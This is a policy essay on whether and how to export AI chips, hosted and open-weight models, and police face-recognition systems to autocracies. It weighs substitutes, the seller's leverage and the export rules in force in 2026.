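A company that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. OpenAI did this to the user in China who had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government placed export controls on them, according to Techdirt's *export controls*. A ministry that had built a service on either model would have had to find a replacement at once. It could have gone to another company, such as China's Alibaba, which offers some of its models only as a hosted service.

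The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, for anyone to download and run (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Once people have copied the model, nobody can take it back. Users can also remove its safeguards (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release many of the best open-weight models, but OpenAI, Google and Amazon have published some too.

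The main drawback of these models for a refused buyer is that they are somewhat behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released its model in early November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

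Other measures give a larger gap. The research group Epoch AI put the average at four months in the first part of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the gap in hacking and related skills was six to seven months in October. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so those scores may overstate open models' abilities. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, though a buyer they refused could not have bought those anyway.

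A delay of a few months in getting the newest AI models hardly matters for much of what autocrats want to do with them. GPT-3, released in 2020, could already write persuasive propaganda, and sorting complaints or summarising a suspect's messages does not require the newest model either. The delay matters more for finding flaws in an opponent's software, because defenders with a better model can fix the flaws first.

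Open models have also become more useful for complex work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a stir in January 2025. The paper describes Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, both from mid-2026, as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers had been paying Anthropic for.

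### The chips underneath

A government that downloads a model still needs hardware to run it. The weights of a 27-billion-parameter model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, take up about 13.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 gigabytes at the same compression, which would take roughly a server with eight data-centre chips. Most governments could obtain one. Serving millions of people or training a large model from scratch takes far more hardware.

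American companies, led by Nvidia, design the most advanced chips. The US government banned their sale to China in October 2022, and a year later it restricted the slower versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with the ban. Geedge then seems to have run short of chips. The company mentioned "GPU limitations" (GPUs are the chips used for AI) in documents from 2024, and its researchers turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores known links between people, places and accounts. Benson and Goldstein conclude that the shortage appears to have slowed the company's work on predicting who might cause trouble.

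The timing fits their explanation, but Geedge might also have found the older method cheaper or more reliable. A chip shortage does little to stop simpler products. Geedge was able to begin working in Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023, when chips were already scarce, because blocking websites takes much less computing power than profiling a population.

Buyers can partly get around a ban on chips. They can rent computing power abroad, so the United States issued a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Tanner in *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil*. They can also wait for Chinese chips. By its own forecast, Huawei will match a future generation of advanced chips by 2031 without the foreign machines it cannot buy. When the United States later allowed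 vetted Chinese customers to buy better chips, the Chinese government blocked the orders, partly to help its own chipmakers.

### Safe cities and weak states

"Safe city" projects, also sold as "smart city" projects, usually combine street cameras and recognition software with a police control room. Feldstein's survey for Carnegie, quoted in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), found smart-city platforms directly linked to public security in at least 56 of the 75 countries with AI surveillance. In the trade data, China had 158 smart-city deals and Germany had 124.

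These figures measure how widely companies have sold the systems, not whether the systems cut crime or unrest. The database's record of one deal comes from a Huawei case study titled "Safe City Service Brings the Future to Laos", and a seller's own case study is poor evidence of results. The better studies of street cameras come from China, which has extensive records of its people and enough police to act on an alert, while many buyers have neither.

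A weak state may gain less from the same product. To catch a wanted person, for example, a camera must be working, the software must recognise the face, the police must have that person's photograph on file, and an officer must respond.

| Step | Capable state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Camera works | 95% | 60% |
| Software recognises the face | 90% | 90% |
| Photograph on file | 95% | 50% |
| Officer responds | 90% | 50% |
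| All four steps succeed | 73% | 14% |

Software that recognised 99 percent of faces would raise the capable state's success rate by about seven percentage points. It would raise the weak state's by little more than one, which is less than the weak state would gain from repairing its cameras.

Internet filters depend less on local officials, because the equipment sits inside the networks and works on everyone's traffic, but they do not always work as planned. Pakistan's first filter could block websites but failed at searching pages for keywords, according to the presentation at the IETF. Geedge's system in Myanmar seems to have worked better, even though the military government was fighting a civil war and had lost control of much of the country. Lantern (2025), which makes a tool for getting around censorship, reports that access to a similar tool, Psiphon, was very limited in Myanmar from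 June 2024 to March 2025. Geedge's customers can also benefit from continuing research at a laboratory linked to the company, according to Lantern, so they need fewer experts of their own.

Falling AI prices could help weak states more in future, especially where AI replaces skills they never had. In late 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A 100-word note is about 130 tokens, so writing one about each of a million people would cost roughly $570 with the cheaper model and $6,500 with the more expensive one. Having the model read each person's records would cost extra, but even a poor government that might never have found enough trained clerks could afford it.

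The government would still need records for the model to process. Pakistan's interception system suggests that a state with a weak civil registry could use the data phone companies already hold on their customers. A weak state that can order those companies to connect their networks to such a system may learn a great deal about its people, though it would still need officers to arrest them.

### What a refusal changes

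A refused buyer's alternatives differ greatly from one layer to the next:

| What the seller refuses | Likely substitute | What the buyer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Older or Chinese chips, computing rented abroad | Scale and speed, possibly for years |
| A hosted model | Another company's model, or an open-weight one | About three months of general progress, more in hacking |
| An open-weight model | A copy from someone else | Almost nothing |
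| A finished surveillance product | Another vendor, often a Chinese one | Some time and money, sometimes nothing |

Suppose, generously, that a new generation of AI would cut a regime's yearly risk of falling from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. If refusing to sell the regime a model delayed that improvement by three months, its total risk of falling would rise by about an eighth of a percentage point. A chip shortage that delayed it by two years would add one percentage point. Refusing chips can therefore have a larger effect than refusing a model, but only on systems that need a lot of computing power. It would do little against a ruler who mainly wants to block websites or find the owner of a phone number.

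## What should be exported, and on what terms?

The case for refusing an export is strongest for face recognition sold to an autocracy's police and weakest for a general AI model that its ministries rent. Chips fall in between, and the case for refusing them depends partly on what AI will be able to do in a few years. Governments wrote the export rules in force in December 2026 mostly to keep AI away from rival armies, and few of those rules deal with what a ruler might do to his own people.

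### The rules in December 2026

Of the five measures below, only the European one has domestic repression among its main grounds:

| Measure | Effect | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| US order on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Barred all foreign nationals for 18 days | National security |
| US rule on the Emirates, July 2026 | Lets the government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence | Defence partnership, trade, safeguards against diversion |
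| Chinese draft catalogue, October 2026 | Would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies | National security, keeping core technology at home |
| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | Requires licences for data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries, and for chip sales to five more countries | Military and intelligence use, diversion |
| EU dual-use regulation, 2021 | Requires licences for some surveillance exports | Repression and human rights abuses, alongside security |

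The main worry behind *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the American rule of 10 July, is diversion, which means passing goods on to a buyer who could not have bought them directly. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, no longer need a licence for advanced chips. The same exemption covers eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies or apply again.

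The US government justified the change by citing Emirati help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own controls on sensitive goods. It did not mention human rights. The rule also lets the Emirati government receive crime-control goods, which include police equipment, without a licence if no other restriction applies. American officials normally consider a buyer's human rights record when they review licence applications for such goods, so they do not make that check when no licence is needed.

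The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), stops Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot buy. It applies to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Cuba and Iran (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Bureau, which runs American export controls, justified the rule by saying that AI could help adversaries with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

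"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. That suits a rule against training large models, but running them takes far fewer chips. A single server with eight chips can run one of the largest open-weight models, so a company helping an embargoed government sort its citizens' messages could rent far more than it needs and stay below the threshold. The interim rule also removes a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

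American officials also used to cite repression as a reason for chip controls. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the controls in 2024, it warned that AI could help governments "monitor, track, and surveil citizens". In January 2026, with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), it began reviewing certain chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its conditions include enough production capacity for American customers, adequate security measures by the buyer and independent testing of the chips.

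The June order was the bluntest of these measures. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. The government lifted the order on 30 June after a review, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

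China's export controls protect its own lead. Its draft of 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to its export catalogue, and others in solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence or central government. Comments closed on 15 November, and most of the listed technologies would remain exportable, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft treats transferring technology separately from providing access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside its controls on large models. The changes would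 probably not affect a foreign police force buying a finished camera network from a Chinese company.

The EU's dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses, and since 2021 it has had a separate provision for surveillance products. If national authorities warn an exporter that a buyer may use such a product for internal repression or serious human rights abuses, the exporter needs a licence, even if the product is not on a control list. An exporter that discovers such a risk itself must report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

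This provision has a large gap. It covers products specially designed to watch people *covertly* by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Phone interception fits that description, but a camera in plain view on a lamp post may not. In its 2024 guidance, the European Commission accepted that face recognition could qualify in some cases, such as when it searches stored video, but left exporters to judge each product. The EU's AI Act restricts police use of face recognition inside the Union but does not stop companies from selling it abroad.

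### Refuse, sell or sell with conditions

Hardly anyone proposes denying all AI to all autocracies. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said after the November rule that the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He objects to selling them to China because it is a rival, and that objection does not extend to friendly monarchies. Amnesty International wants governments to ban the export of face recognition for mass surveillance, whoever the buyer is.

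The Trump administration favours selling widely to countries it does not regard as adversaries. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), it committed to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial uses. The administration's former AI adviser David Sacks argued in 2025 that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* raised the same worry in 2024, though it also considered more restrictive options. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the July rule to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy towards Iran and to new revenue for American companies.

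Supporters of selling often add that it gives the seller leverage, but this weakens the argument that selling keeps the Chinese out, and vice versa. A ruler who could easily buy from China has little to fear from an American threat to cut him off. If he couldn't, the threat is strong, but there is less need to sell to him to keep the Chinese out. Both arguments can hold only if switching to China is possible but expensive.

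Selling with conditions is the middle course. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an October 2024 essay that democracies keep the most powerful AI from their adversaries and share its benefits with other countries in return for support. The conditions imposed in practice have been narrower. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. This is evidence that a seller can change a buyer's behaviour, but the change concerned a rival supplier and did not require the ruler to give up anything at home.

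AI companies also decide separately whom to sell to and whom to take investment from. OpenAI has welcomed the Gulf states as both customers and investors. The Emirati state fund MGX owns shares in it, and OpenAI presents its projects with foreign governments as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI. Anthropic is stricter about customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. Two months earlier, in a memo leaked to *Wired*, Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf. He was unhappy about enriching dictators, but thought the company would struggle to stay at the frontier without that capital.

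Amodei still opposed building large training centres in the region, because a government could use the machines to gain power. He was right to distinguish this from accepting investment, since a shareholder does not receive a copy of the technology. But, as he acknowledged, a company that hopes for more investment may hesitate to offend the investor.

### Four questions for a seller

The evidence on what keeps autocracies in power suggests four questions about any particular sale:

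- What would the buyer get otherwise?
- Which of the regime's supports does the product strengthen?
- Can the seller see misuse, and withdraw the product if it happens?
- Who bears the cost of a refusal?

The list omits the regime's nationality and its relations with Washington because they are a poor guide to whether a product will help a ruler stay in power. They do matter for military rivalry, which is a legitimate reason for export controls.

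Here is how three common exports compare:

| Export | Substitute | What it strengthens | Control after the sale | Who loses from a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for a state-controlled data centre | Older or Chinese chips | Whatever the state chooses to run | Very little | The chipmaker, local firms and researchers |
| Hosted model for ministries | An open-weight model, months behind | Mostly administration and services | Some visibility, immediate withdrawal | People who use public services |
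| Face recognition for police | Another vendor, often Chinese | Targeted repression | Little | The vendor, some crime victims |

### Chips in a state-controlled data centre

Refusing to export chips is most effective against a ruler who plans to train his own models or run AI agents throughout the government, but does little to stop one who only wants to search a watch list.

A seller cannot see what its chips are computing once they are in a building the buyer controls. Some American legislators want chips to report their location, which would help detect smuggling but would not show whether a chip in the right building is scheduling hospital appointments or analysing journalists' phone records.

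The seller also cannot easily take the chips back and can only refuse to supply more. If a data centre replaces a fifth of its chips each year, a ban on new deliveries leaves it with 80 percent of its computing power after one year and 40 percent after three. The ban would therefore have little effect on a ruler facing an election or an uprising this year.

A reasonable policy would therefore send large orders only to data centres that an independent company runs for many customers, and keep them away from armies, police forces and intelligence services. Small orders are hardly worth controlling, because eight chips are easy to obtain and hard to trace. The July rule for the Emirates does the opposite, letting the armed forces receive chips without a licence but barring an ordinary state-owned corporation from doing so unless Washington approves it.

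Refusing to export has drawbacks besides lost sales. Universities and start-ups in the country would go without the technology, although they have no say in how the police behave. The country's government may also retaliate. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

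### Who controls the data centre in Abu Dhabi?

Having foreign companies operate a country's data centres is supposed to solve the problem of control. In May 2025, OpenAI, G42, Oracle and other partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts planned to open in 2026. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Gunitsky concludes that American companies, subject to American law, will run the infrastructure behind the Emirates' AI ambitions and will answer partly to Washington.

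The June order showed that Washington can cut off a model within hours. But the government was acting on a security worry about the model, not on any foreign ruler's conduct, so the order is not evidence that Washington would cut off a model to stop repression. The United States has so far used its leverage over the Emirates for other aims, such as keeping chips from China and turning G42 into an American company. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return for the July concessions.

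A threat to withdraw service deters misuse only if

*q* × *L* > *B*

where *q* is the chance that the operator or its government would carry out the threat, *L* is what the ruler would lose, and *B* is what he gains from the misuse. Suppose that losing the data centre would cost him $1 billion and that using it against his opponents is worth $50 million to him. He will hold back if he thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 5 percent. If he has chips of his own, so that losing the data centre would cost him only $100 million, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

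The July rule moved the Emirates towards the weaker case by letting government agencies buy their own chips without asking permission. This change lowered *L* just as the foreign-operated centre was supposed to become a source of leverage.

There are also reasons to think that *q* is low. The United States wants Emirati help against Iran. OpenAI would lose computing power that it needs for its own customers, and might upset an investor. These give the ruler some leverage in return. The threat is most believable in a dispute that Washington cares about more than the alliance, such as one over the transfer of chips to China. Washington is unlikely to care that much about the arrest of a few dissidents.

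The operators may not notice such misuse anyway. At about two kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts would power roughly 100,000 chips. A security agency needs eight of them to run a large open-weight model, less than a hundredth of one percent of the total, and it could rent them through an ordinary company. An operator could not detect this from electricity use, so it would have to know its customers well.

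If the operators left, the building and the chips would stay in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati company could take over the machines, as Geedge took over Sandvine's hardware in Pakistan, and try to run an open-weight model on them. It would lose OpenAI's models and the operators' expertise, but that would be a smaller loss than losing the whole centre.

Having foreigners run the system may even make the ruler safer at home. Gunitsky points out that foreign guards are one of the oldest protections against a coup, citing the Byzantine emperors' Varangian Guard, whose members came from northern Europe. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi belongs to no local tribe or regiment and has little to gain from a coup. A ruler who fears his own officers more than he fears Washington could therefore find the arrangement attractive.

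Letting a foreign operator run the chips still has advantages over selling them to the state. The operator can keep its model weights from the government, refuse particular customers and let auditors inspect the site. For these powers to provide leverage over repression, the contract would have to list the forbidden uses and specify who decides whether they have occurred. The American government would also have to stop selling the same chips directly to the agencies it was trying to restrain.

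### A hosted model for ministries

A hosted model is easier to withdraw and easier to replace. A ministry that was refused access could download an open-weight model about three months behind the best closed one, so refusal would have little effect on how long the regime lasts. It might affect the public more. In Tajikistan, honest firms paid less in taxes and bribes once they could file their taxes online, and people who need a permit or a pension could gain as much from a competent assistant.

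The seller's staff or software can detect some misuse, such as a request for a list of government critics, and close the customer's account. But a ministry can misuse a model through requests that look ordinary. Suppose a tax office uses one to choose 1,000 of the country's 100,000 companies for audit. If 200 companies have given money to the opposition, a random selection would include about two of them. If 40 are selected, something is wrong, but the seller would notice only if it knew which companies had donated. To find out, it would have to compile a list of opposition donors, which would itself be useful to the secret police.

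A better safeguard is to sell to each ministry separately. A health service and an interior ministry would have separate accounts, different permitted uses and no shared records, so the seller could supply the health service and refuse the interior ministry. The seller could also publish statistics on how officials use the model, so that journalists and exiles who know the country could look for patterns.

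Governments may resist these terms, and many will want to run the model on their own servers, where the seller can't see how it is used. If they insist, the seller should judge the deal more like a sale of chips than a hosted service.

Withdrawing access also weakens a seller's future leverage. After the June cut-off, cautious governments outside the United States had a new reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup. A seller that wants to keep its leverage should therefore state in advance what would make it withdraw. It should also give hospitals and pension offices time to switch systems, because an abrupt cut-off hurts patients before it hurts the ruler.

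### Face recognition for police

Face recognition strengthens targeted repression more directly than the other two exports, as the Chinese protest studies and the arrests in Moscow suggest.

Refusing to sell the system will seldom bring a regime down. If we generously assume that the system cuts the risk of an uprising by a quarter, it lowers the regime's yearly risk of falling by about 0.21 percentage points. If the police find another vendor in six months, the refusal causes a one-time increase in that risk of about 0.1 percentage points.

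The effect on individuals is an easier reason to defend for delaying exports. In the 660 Chinese counties that piloted police cameras, the authorities took roughly 60 more political prisoners a year in total. Delaying the cameras by six months in those counties would have spared about 30 people from a year in prison or worse. That is a rough figure from one country, but the delay would mostly have cost a vendor some profit.

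Conditions of sale are hardest to enforce on police surveillance systems, which weakens the argument that selling one with conditions is better than leaving the sale to a Chinese vendor that would attach none. The system usually runs on police servers, and a search for a missing child looks the same as a search for a protester. Flock, the American maker of licence plate cameras, cannot detect abusive users even in a democracy with courts and a free press. A vendor that withdraws can stop updates, but the installed software may keep working for years.

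Refusals work best when vendors act together. If five vendors could supply a police force with a system and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing, all five will refuse only about a third of the time. If one vendor is certain to sell, the police can always get the system. Western governments cannot make Chinese companies refuse, so a joint American and European ban would mainly make the system more expensive or worse in some places. The ban would do more if it also covered components, maintenance and updates, for which buyers still partly depend on Western companies.

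Refusing a sale can hurt people in the buying country, because police also use these systems to catch thieves and killers. A seller could instead offer tools with less potential for political use, such as software for matching fingerprints from a crime scene. Sales to civilian bodies also need care, because police may gain access to their systems. Moscow's police, for example, have used the metro's face-recognition system against protesters. A contract that forbids police access gives little protection where the law exempts the security services from it.

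### When forecasts change the answer

The advice on chips depends on what one expects of future AI, while the advice on police face recognition does not. As long as AI mainly helps officials and soldiers do their jobs, a large data centre adds only modestly to a regime's security, and selling chips to a well-run one can be reasonable. If AI comes to replace those people, the same chips could run the software for armed drones or a bureaucracy that never refuses an order.

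Chips last about five years, so a seller has to consider what AI will be able to do in that time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI becomes able to replace enough officers and officials to eliminate the risk of a coup. Coups account for about 1.75 percentage points of a 5 percent yearly risk, so the expected reduction is 0.175 points, nearly as much as the generous estimate for police face recognition. The ruler would also need drones and loyal engineers, and he might never get them. Sellers can largely ignore this possibility if they put its chance at 1 percent, but they should be very reluctant to ship chips to an autocrat's army if they put it at 50 percent.

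This uncertainty favours renting out hosted services over selling chips. A company can review a hosted service every year and stop it if AI begins to take over work that officials could once refuse to do. It cannot do that with chips it has already delivered. The July rule creates the greater risk where the forecasts matter most, because it lets the Emirati armed forces receive chips without a licence and sets no expiry date, while the approval for G42 runs out in April 2027.

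Even a rented service becomes harder for its supplier to cut off as more of the state depends on it. If the Emirates succeed in handing half of their government services to AI agents that run on a foreign model, the supplier could halt much of the government by withdrawing the model. That would also stop pensions, permits and hospital appointments for millions of people, so the supplier might well decide not to use this leverage against any repression short of a massacre.
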